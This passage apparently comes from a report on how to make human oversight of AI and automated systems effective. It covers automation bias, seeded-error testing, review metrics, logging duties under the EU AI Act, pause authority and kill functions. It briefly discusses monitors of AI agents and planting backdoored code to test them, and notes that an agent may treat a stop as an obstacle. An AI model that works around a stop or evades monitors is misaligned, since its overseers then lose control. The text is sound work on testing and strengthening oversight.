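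*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. Combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content. They also did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, probably because people who know a subject well are better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

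Those experiments ended before most current language models existed, but later medical trials have not overturned the finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three:

- In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.
- In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.
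- In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

These trials measure average performance on prepared cases. An organisation may still want a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy if that person prevents rare, severe errors. It would need evidence that the reviewer prevents them, and the Claude Code experiment is a reason not to assume this.

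### Conditions that affect how many errors people catch

The studies differ in many ways at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of each condition. Still, several differences recur.

#### How often the system is wrong

When errors are rare, accepting any given output is nearly always right. The pathologists' AI was right in 97.7% of the assisted diagnoses, which gave them little reason to question a particular one. In the claims system, more than half of all flags are wrong, so a caseworker expects to disagree and gets plenty of practice at it.

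Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate also matter. The radiologists had learned to trust the system during the first ten mammograms, but 30% of the suggestions after that were wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a warning light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the warnings.

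#### Whether reviewers have independent information

The child-welfare staff could compare a score with what the caller had told them. The HR and banking professionals saw only the information the system had used, so they could disagree with how it weighted that information but could not discover that it had missed a fact. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they can consult a source the system did not use, or at least open the original evidence.

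Information from the same system is a poor substitute. When the language model gave a supporting citation, the 46 doctors adopted 77% of its right answers, up from 34%, but resisted only 35% of its wrong ones, down from 92%. A citation helps a reviewer who opens it and checks that it supports the answer. Here, the mere presence of a citation seems to have persuaded doctors of both right and wrong answers, much as explanations did in the experiments described earlier.

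#### Time and workload

Participants in the hiring study had less than a minute for each résumé. Those in the Claude Code study had to answer repeated requests while doing other work. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and a developer spent 30 seconds reviewing each command, it would take more than eight hours of review, on average, to see one dangerous command. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it would take about 61 hours to stop one.

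When approval requests become a burden, people avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some time switched off permission requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. An organisation that requires approval for everything may get less review than one that requires it only for a few important actions.

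An automated check can reduce the number of commands a person has to review and raise the share of them that are dangerous. If one in 1,000 commands is dangerous, a check that stopped 89% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones would send a person about 11 of every 1,000. About one in 12 of those would be dangerous. The reviewer could then spend several minutes on each.

#### What exactly they review

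A single command may be hard to judge out of context. Deleting a folder, for example, could remove temporary files or the only copy of a database. Anthropic's check receives information about unsaved changes before it evaluates certain destructive commands, but a person who reads only the command would not have that information. A plan shows people the purpose and order of the actions, but an agent can depart from an approved plan, so reviewing plans cannot fully replace checks on dangerous actions.

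#### Why asking reviewers is not enough

Reviewers' accounts don't reliably show how much they depend on a system. In the Commission's experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. In the hiring study, even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

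Doctors show the same gap. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that an incorrect AI classification of patients influenced most doctors' treatment decisions, whatever they thought of AI or its reliability. The mostly nurse participants described earlier trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. To learn whether staff catch errors, an organisation therefore has to observe their decisions on cases with known answers, because a survey of their attitudes may be misleading.

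### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US scholar of technology and public policy, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. In his view, people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require, so the policies give governments a false sense of security. This makes it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

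Facial recognition is an example of what Green fears. The Home Office defended police use of biased search software by pointing out that trained people check every match. But in the experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people became much worse at matching faces when the AI's prediction was wrong. The participants faced no consequences for mistakes, so police officers may take more care, but the Home Office would need to show that they do.

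One reply is that the first step is too general. The child-welfare staff did respond to wrong scores, and the 46 doctors kept nearly two thirds of their right answers when given wrong advice. People can catch errors in some conditions, so there is reason to choose and test those conditions instead of giving up on review. This weakens Green's claim about what people can do, but not the complaint that many policies simply assume people will catch errors.

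Defenders also value human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together* argues that keeping people involved in AI decisions is a normative and political choice, which societies may make even if machines could perform the oversight. A claimant may reasonably want to explain an unusual situation to someone who can respond. That is a good argument for a right to be heard, but it does not show that a caseworker who spends 30 seconds on each file makes the system safer.

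Green's criticism applies more strongly to some laws than to others. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a provider cannot use a reviewer to excuse failing the other requirements. Under other rules, a person's involvement removes protections. US agencies have avoided the requirements for high-impact AI by arguing that an official makes the decision, and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under such rules, an organisation benefits from having a reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors.

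Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He does not propose removing people. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for human control to be assessed continuously and rigorously, and warns that without this, oversight could make matters worse for the people affected. EDPS defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", a standard that an organisation can fail. Most of Green's critics could accept a duty to test, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

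Requiring evidence has drawbacks, because testing delays systems that might improve on poor human decisions, and people may behave differently in a trial than in daily work. For a low-risk use, a small pilot may be enough. But where an organisation relies on reviewers to justify accepting a weak system, it should treat their performance as an acceptance criterion with its own pass mark. For example, the exception the benefits agency granted its classifier makes sense only if caseworkers recognise more than seven in eight of the ineligible claims they read. The agency could test this before launch by giving them past claims with known answers, and refuse approval if they fell short.

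## What records show that oversight works?

Organisations often report an override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers replace. This rate alone is weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose three teams each check 10,000 outputs a month and override 200, a rate of 2%.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 200 | 200 | 100 |
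| Right outputs that reviewers replace with wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left after review | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |

Team A catches every error and team B catches one in five. Team C removes 100 errors but adds 100 new ones, so the total stays the same.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a system that is known to make errors is not reviewing it. The comparison also gives an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 10% of the system's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 2%, they catch at most 20% of the errors. They may catch far fewer, as team C does.

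### What to measure instead

Three figures describe a reviewer's effect:

- the catch rate, or share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct
- the wrong-override rate, or share of right outputs that they replace with wrong ones
- the net change in harm, after counting the cost of the reviews

Suppose the benefits agency's letter system refers 1,200 updates a month to caseworkers, and 240 of them are wrong. Caseworkers correct 60% of the wrong updates (144) and introduce errors into 5% of the 960 right ones (48), which leaves 96 fewer errors. At €200 per error, this saves €19,200. The reviews cost €10 each, or €12,000 in total, so the agency gains €7,200. If caseworkers introduced errors into 10% of the right updates, the saving would drop to €9,600 and the agency would lose €2,400, even though caseworkers would still correct 60% of the wrong updates.

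Because errors differ so much in cost, the agency should also report the catch rate for each level of severity.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Using AI-flagged review alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, and 21 reached it if reviewers corrected all of them. Failed corrections still took review time. The simulation assumed these correction rates, but an agency has to measure its own.

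### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation puts into the material a reviewer checks. If reviewers find 20 of 100 seeded errors, the catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. This shows that they miss most errors, but the interval is too wide to show whether a new screen design has raised the rate from 20% to 25%.

The catch rate depends on the mix of seeded errors. If reviewers find 18 of 50 obvious errors and 2 of 50 subtle ones, they catch 20% overall but only 4% of the subtle errors. An organisation that seeded only obvious errors would report 36%.

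The test should also include outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. These cases would show whether the agency's caseworkers recognise more than seven in eight (87.5%) of the ineligible claims they read, as the exception for its claims classifier assumes. If they recognised 95 of 100 known ineligible claims, the interval would run from 89% to 98%, above the required 87.5%. If they recognised 93, it would run from 86% to 97%, and the agency would need a larger test.

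#### The precedent in airport security

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener responds. US airports were preparing to use it by 2000 so that the aviation regulator could judge how well security teams performed, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

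*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It calculates how many images each screener must see before the scores reliably distinguish one screener from another. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance.

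| Reliability | Suitable use | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about one person | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about one person | 357 | 728 |

Making a test k times as long raises its reliability from r to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

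Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to 0.82. At this airport, the formula closely matched the results.

The number of images needed rose because average detection went above 90%, which left little difference between screeners. They may have become more skilled or learnt to recognise the images. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few images for a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough for 0.9.

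Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better in covert tests, so the scores measure a relevant skill. But screeners detected only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images. A catch rate from seeded errors may therefore overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, especially if the seeded errors look artificial. The airport's data also had no usable figure for false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons such as liquids.

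#### Where to insert the error

A deliberately planted error tests the whole chain if it is added before an automated check, but only the person if it is added afterward. Under EU aviation security rules, in the 2015 text on EUR-Lex, software that clears simple X-ray images without a screener must not clear images that contain a threat projected as a test, so these images still reach the screener.

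In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose testing the whole chain of oversight at companies that develop advanced AI. They suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of a company's internal AI agents and measuring the share that both automated monitors and people miss. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside samples from real patients.

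The whole-chain figure matters because people see so little of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people read about 50 of them. Even a perfect reviewer would see only one flagged transcript in 2,000, although automated filtering should make those 50 more important than average. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who read these transcripts. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands in Claude Code measured hired testers instead.

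#### Cost, fairness and gaming

Seeding takes time from real work. If the benefits agency added 27 test claims to the 900 that its system flags each month, caseworkers would spend about 13.5 hours a month on the test claims, at 30 minutes each. Someone would also have to write convincing claims and make sure that none led to a payment or a letter. For AI agents, the test must show the reviewer a dangerous command in place of the original text without making that command executable.

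At that rate, the agency would have 100 results for the whole team in under four months, but each of its three caseworkers would see only nine test claims a month. If the airport's figures applied here, each caseworker's score would take more than ten months to reach even the lowest reliability in the table. Judging individuals sooner would be unfair, because a caseworker who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer in a set of ten.

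Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the EU requires extra training for those below a threshold. The benefits agency could use early results to improve the screen, the workload or everyone's training, but wait for enough data before acting on one person's score. It should tell staff that it uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. Immediate feedback also lets staff learn from the errors they miss.

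Reviewers can game a test by learning to recognise its cases. According to earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. For ready-made images of whole bags, the EU rules require a library large enough that a screener should not see the same image twice within 12 months. An independent person should select the errors, because managers can game the test by choosing easy ones, and the organisation should replace errors that nearly everyone catches.

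A screener who suspects a bag and gets feedback that it contains no projected threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. This is one reason airports still need covert tests.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. This review measures performance on real errors in their actual proportions.

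The organisation should sample accepted and overridden outputs separately, since a simple random sample would contain few overrides. Suppose reviewers accept 9,800 outputs and override 200. A second review finds that 16 of 200 sampled accepted outputs (8%) were wrong and 10 of 100 sampled overrides (10%) were mistaken.

| | System was wrong | System was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers overrode | 180 | 20 |
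| Reviewers accepted | 784 | 9,016 |

The estimated catch rate is 180 / 964, or 19%, and the wrong-override rate is 20 / 9,036, or 0.2%. Because of sampling error in the accepted outputs alone, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 27%. Even so, the organisation now knows that its 2% override rate resembles team B's, not team A's.

The second reviewer can also be wrong, and may share the first one's blind spots. If both trust a forged payslip, for example, they will agree on the wrong answer. A third person should settle disagreements, and the organisation should report how often they occur. Very rare errors may not appear in the sample, so seeding is more practical for those.

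The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit guidance, recommends testing a review process on a sample of decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees.

### Comparison with later outcomes

Sometimes later evidence reveals the right answer, so a decision can be checked without depending on another reviewer's opinion. For example, tax records may show that a claimant earned more than they declared, or a patient may develop a cancer that the screening missed.

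Outcome data often arrive late. The MASAI breast screening trial had to follow some women for two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. An agency that took that long to discover that its review process was poor would already have made thousands of decisions with it.

A caseworker's decision on a flagged claim can also determine whether anyone learns it was wrong. A later audit can check a claim the caseworker paid, but the agency corrects a wrong refusal mainly when the claimant appeals, and many people with good claims may not appeal. The agency would then discover its wrong payments more often than its wrong refusals. It could reduce this bias by auditing a random sample of paid and refused claims, thoroughly enough to establish the right answer for each.

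### Checklists or tests?

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't specify what share of bad outputs overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to audit this oversight. With a checklist, the auditor might confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been trained on its limits. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly.

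A checklist is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can show compliance on paper without showing that oversight reduces harm. An exhaustive list is also hard to write, because an auditor could always add another requirement about staff skills, working hours or the screen. Empirical tests provide direct evidence, but they need people trained in research methods, and their results may not apply to another workplace. It is unclear how often to repeat these tests when software and staff change.

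Both approaches share some problems. Experts disagree about which outputs are unfair, so a test may have no agreed right answer. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, so neither a training certificate nor a single experiment can prove that someone has it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its design afterwards as the best available. Small businesses would bear much of the uncertainty because few can afford a compliance department.

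They suggest combining the methods, for instance by using an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That condition is too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear but misleading result. The agency could truthfully tick every box for training, authority and a stop button while its caseworkers caught only one error in five. Testing matters most where a weak system is accepted because people review its outputs, as in the agency's exception.

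Regulators still use checklists. In May, EDPS (2026) published one for EU institutions to assess their own oversight of automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers logs, performance indicators, appeals and the analysis of failures, among other subjects. These are useful to check, but an institution can have a performance indicator and still perform badly on it. CEN's draft European standard on oversight may go further, since its contents list includes a clause on testing for automation bias.

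Routine measurements can fill some of the gap between a checklist and a full experiment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes several, including the catch rate on seeded faults over time, the same rate when reviewers work unaided, and the median review time compared with the time available. A large difference between the aided and unaided catch rates would suggest the system's output is misleading reviewers. Most of these measurements need a good record of each decision.

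### What one decision record should contain

This is a record of one flagged claim from the agency's classifier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Application of 9 March 2027, two payslips and an employer's letter, saved as they were at the time |
| System version | Classifier 2.3, cut-off 70 |
| Output | Score of 78, flagged |
| Confidence | About 40 in 100 past claims with similar scores were ineligible |
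| What the caseworker saw | Score, declared income beside the payslips, and a warning about claimants with several employers |
| Decision | Flag cleared, €640 paid |
| Reason | The system counted income from a job that ended in January. The employer's letter confirms the date. |
| Time taken | 26 minutes from opening the file to the decision |
| Identity | Caseworker 12, authorised to clear flags |

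Recording the system version lets the agency compare results before and after an update. If the claimant later corrects the file, a reasonable decision would look careless without a saved copy of the original input. A record of what the caseworker saw helps the agency tell whether the caseworker overlooked the employer's letter or the screen never displayed it.

When caseworkers record why they overrode a flag, the override is useful beyond that one claim. If ten caseworkers report that the system counted income from old jobs, the supplier has a fault to fix. Caseworkers should also record their reasons when they uphold a flag.

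Review times can reveal a problem but cannot prove good work. If the median fell to two minutes for files that take 20 to read, caseworkers could not be reading them properly. A time of 26 minutes could mean careful work, or it could include an unrelated phone call.

This record does not show that the decision was right, so the agency should link the record to any second review and later outcome. It should also mark seeded cases in a separate file that caseworkers cannot open, and limit access to the records, which contain personal data about claimants and details of employees' work.

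### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. These duties will apply to systems like the agency's from December 2027.

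Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to check decisions against outcomes. If the agency wrongly paid a claim in March and compared its payments with tax records 14 months later, it could have deleted the log long before it discovered the mistake. CEN's draft logging standard links retention to the type of harm. Where harm is irreversible, the provider would have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

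The draft requires logging that helps identify risks and substantial changes to the system, supports monitoring after sale, and lets deployers monitor operation. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. A log could therefore record that nobody opened a claim that was due for review.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or provider can check that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log can meet this definition without recording why a caseworker agreed with a score. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but a name does not show how carefully they checked it. For most other uses, the deployer will have to add the reviewer's reasons and the time taken to its own records.

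### Documenting the whole arrangement

Individual records also cannot show whether two people each thought the other was responsible. To address this gap, Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing the whole oversight arrangement.

| Part | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|
| Task | The work and its risks, the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation around them |
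| Oversight | Its goals and measurable outcomes, supporting technology, personnel, and reporting lines |
| Process | How overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene |

The organisation completes the last two parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

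Their hiring case concerns software that transcribes applicants' interviews and scores their suitability. Poor audio or an unfamiliar accent can cause transcription errors and lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches performance across groups, and compliance officers assess reports of unfairness. When the researchers wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found that responsibility might be split between two designated overseers, with neither clearly required to act, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

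The completed template contains other warning signs. The hiring manager must check the system but also has to fill the position quickly, which is a reason to accept its scores. All the overseers decide for themselves when to intervene. The technician and the compliance officers can each stop the scoring, but the case gives no error rate at which they must.

The evidence for the template comes from its own designers. They report that it exposed gaps in all four cases, but they did not test whether filling those gaps prevented harm. The template has a place for measurable outcomes of oversight, such as a lower error rate, but that part is missing from the hiring case. An organisation could enter its catch rate and wrong-override rate there, with the date of the last test and the name of the person who must respond if either rate gets worse.

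## Who may pause a system, and on what signal?

Measuring a system's error rate or catch rate protects people only if someone is required to act when it gets worse. An organisation should decide in advance which results should trigger an investigation, which should trigger a pause, and who may order the pause.

### Warning and action limits

Suppose the benefits agency expects 4% of the updates that its letter system makes without review to be wrong. Each week, caseworkers check 200 of these updates at random, so they should find eight errors on average. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 2.8. Factories use control charts to monitor this kind of variation in quality. A chart usually has a warning limit two standard deviations above the average and an action limit three above it.

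| Errors in 200 updates | Meaning | How often chance alone produces this |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 | Normal | Most weeks |
| 14 or more | Warning | Once in 32 weeks |
| 17 or more | Action | Once in 330 weeks, or about six years |

After a warning, staff might look for a common cause among the errors and check more updates the following week. At the action limit, the stop authority has to decide within a set time whether to restrict the system, pause it or let it run.

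Very low counts also deserve attention. At a true error rate of 4%, a week with one error or none is about as rare as a week with 17 or more. A count that low may mean that the system has improved or that the caseworkers have stopped reading carefully.

The action limit is slow to detect a modest rise in the error rate. If the true rate rises to 6%, caseworkers find 12 errors in an average week, and the chance of finding 17 or more is only 9.5%. The average wait is therefore 1 / 0.095, or between ten and eleven weeks. In that time, the system would make about 470 more wrong updates than the agency expected.

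#### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart finds such a rise sooner because it adds up small excesses from week to week. If x is this week's number of errors, the running total is

new total = max(0, old total + x − 10)

Suppose an agency expects eight errors per period and wants to detect a rise to 12. It keeps a running total, adding each period's errors and subtracting 10, the midpoint between eight and 12. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later rise. The agency acts when the total reaches 10.

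| Week | Errors | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | +3 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | +2 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| 5 | 14 | +4 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | +3 | 12 (action) |

No single week came near 17. At a true error rate of 6%, this chart takes about five and a half weeks on average to signal, roughly half as long as the action limit takes. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 400 weeks.

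The action limit is better at detecting a sudden jump. If the error rate rises to 10%, the first week's count has about an 80% chance of reaching 17, but only a little more than a 50% chance of pushing the running total from zero to 10. An agency can use both charts and accept a few more false alarms.

#### False alarms and late outcomes

The more measures an agency charts, the more false alarms it will get. An agency that watched 20 independent measures in this way, perhaps for different letter types and groups of claimants, would have a 47% chance of at least one false warning in any week. A chart would reach an action limit by chance about every 16 weeks. Staff who investigate many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, so the agency should chart only measures it is prepared to act on.

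The formula also assumes that only chance changes the count. If difficult letters arrive every January, the agency should base its limits on several past years, or it will get a false alarm every winter.

Some errors are discovered only months later, for example when tax records arrive. If that takes six months, a chart of confirmed errors can't show a rise until at least six months after it began. If the error rate rose from 4% to 6%, the system would by then have made more than 1,000 extra wrong updates. Earlier signals include a change in the share of letters the system refers to caseworkers, more overrides, and more complaints. These can justify extra checks but don't prove that the error rate has risen.

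Recent decisions can also look better than they are because the people affected have had little time to appeal. The agency should compare appeals filed within the same length of time after each decision, such as 30 days for both January's and February's decisions.

### What a wrongful stop costs

A full pause may not be the right response to reaching an action limit. When the agency pauses the letter system, caseworkers handle about 440 more updates a day, which costs €4,400 at €10 each. If they get 5% of these updates wrong and each error costs €200, a one-day pause has the following results.

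| True error rate of the system | Errors if it runs | Errors by hand | Net result of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (false alarm) | 18 | 22 | Loses €5,280 |
| 6% | 26 | 22 | Loses €3,520 |
| 10% | 44 | 22 | Breaks even |
| 20% | 88 | 22 | Gains €8,800 |

The break-even point matches the escalation threshold of 0.90 derived earlier, because pausing the system means referring every update to a person. At an error rate of 6%, the agency should find the cause and perhaps refer the worst type of letter to a person, while the system keeps handling the rest.

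The stop authority rarely knows the true rate when the alarm comes. If the rate is either 4% or 20%, a pause is worthwhile when the probability that it is 20% exceeds about 38% (5,280 / 14,080). This threshold is much lower when a fault could cause a very large or irreversible loss, because the harm from a day's delay would then far outweigh the cost of a day of manual work.

### Who should hold the power?

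One common arrangement lets many people pause a system and only a few restart it. In Toyota's factories, for example, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord that stops the production line if nobody fixes the fault in time.

The people closest to the work often notice a fault first, and waiting for a senior manager to pause the system lets the harm continue. An unnecessary pause is usually easy to end, while a wrong payment or a leaked file may be impossible to undo. Restarting requires more evidence than pausing because someone has to show that the fault is gone. The staff under the most pressure to clear a backlog are poorly placed to judge that.

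Letting many people pause a system also has drawbacks. If 30 people have that power and each uses it wrongly once in five years, the organisation will have an average of six wrongful stops a year. An attacker who took over any one of their accounts could shut down the service. Each person might also assume that somebody else will act, leaving nobody responsible for pausing the system.

Limiting the scope and length of each person's pause avoids much of this. The agency could divide the power as follows.

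| Person or software | May pause | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Any caseworker | One type of letter | The end of the day |
| Duty manager | The whole system | The director decides on a restart |
| Payment software | All payments, if the day's total exceeds a fixed limit | The duty manager has checked the cause |
| Director of benefits | The whole system | The restart conditions are met |

Letting more staff pause the system does not dilute responsibility, because the duty manager must still act when the system reaches an action limit. As with overrides, managers should not punish staff for a reasonable pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or staff will wait for proof before pausing the system.

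### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Financial firms have faced this problem for longer because trading software can lose money faster than people can discuss what to do. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a firm that uses trading algorithms must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in an emergency. The firm must know which algorithm and trader sent each order. Its compliance staff must at all times be able to use the kill function directly or contact someone who can. Real-time monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

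Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff had installed new order-routing code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an old, unused function came back into operation and kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. While handling 212 customer orders, the software sent millions of orders to the market and traded 397 million shares.

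Before the market opened, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but no software enforced it. Without a written procedure for such an incident, staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault there.

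Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a person who took five minutes to decide would have cost the firm $50 million. Limits on fast, expensive failures should therefore act automatically. But even a perfect kill function would only have stopped new orders. Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought by mistake.

### What companies say about stopping agents

An AI agent may treat a stop as an obstacle to finishing its task. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from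 2027.

A rule like this describes how a model should behave, so an organisation still needs a way to stop the model when it doesn't follow the rule. Ordinary software outside the agent can cancel its passwords and block its access to payments, whatever the agent does.

Companies also make promises about whole models. In a statement in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a company that appears to be Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The company decides what "sufficiently" means, so an outsider would struggle to show that it should have paused.

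### Legal triggers

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. "Reason to consider" is a lower standard than proof, which favours early pauses. The Act sets no error rate for suspension, so the agency would have to decide which results on its charts meet that standard.

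Serious incidents carry a separate reporting duty. They include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the provider first, then the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report it as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, within these limits after becoming aware of the incident:

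- 15 days in general
- 10 days for a death
- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement

A wrongly refused benefit could be a serious incident if it breached someone's fundamental rights, but a spelling mistake in a letter could not. The agency should decide in advance who judges whether an error is a serious incident, because a caseworker may see only a single mistake.

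These duties may not cover many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which suits agents poorly. Occasional checks, they add, don't equip regulators to intervene in an agent's actions. A deployer of an agent outside the high-risk category should therefore write its own rule for suspending the agent.

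In the United States, the duty on federal agencies to discontinue non-compliant high-impact uses is another legal trigger.

#### Changes agreed in advance

A paused system usually needs a repair, and the repair can need approval. The FDA lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. If a changed version fails the plan's performance criteria, the company should not release it.

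Suppose a retinal scanner starts missing disease in images from a new camera. If the scanner's change plan covers retraining for new cameras and sets the required sensitivity, the company can repair and retest it under that plan. A repair outside the plan may need a new FDA review. These plans cover changes to a device but not when to stop using it, so a clinic needs a separate limit for that decision.

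Similarly, Article 13 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Eduverse, requires the instructions for use to list any changes that the provider determined in advance at the initial conformity assessment.

### Why stopping is hard

Some systems, like the Waymo cars that waited in traffic during the San Francisco power cut, have no safe state to enter, and a stop button does not give them one.

Even with a safe state, the agency may not have enough people to take over. Its caseworkers spend about 450 hours a month reading the 900 claims that the classifier flags. If the agency paused the classifier and read all 10,000 claims at the same pace, it would need 5,000 hours a month, or 33 full-time caseworkers instead of three. Reading a random sample, returning to an earlier version of the classifier or paying all low-value claims might be more realistic. Each option lets through some errors, so the director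 should choose one before an emergency.

Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. Suppose an agent deletes a claimant's old bank details, and the duty manager stops it before it adds the new ones. The claimant has no account on file, and the next payment fails. The agent's software should save both changes together or neither, and keep a list of open tasks that a person can finish. The stop must also apply to unsent emails, scheduled payments and any other agents the first one has started.

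Other services may depend on the paused system. If payment software treats a missing score as zero, pausing the claims classifier would release every claim without review. The agency can find such faults by practising a pause on a quiet day and measuring the time from the signal until the last action stops.

### Two documented pauses

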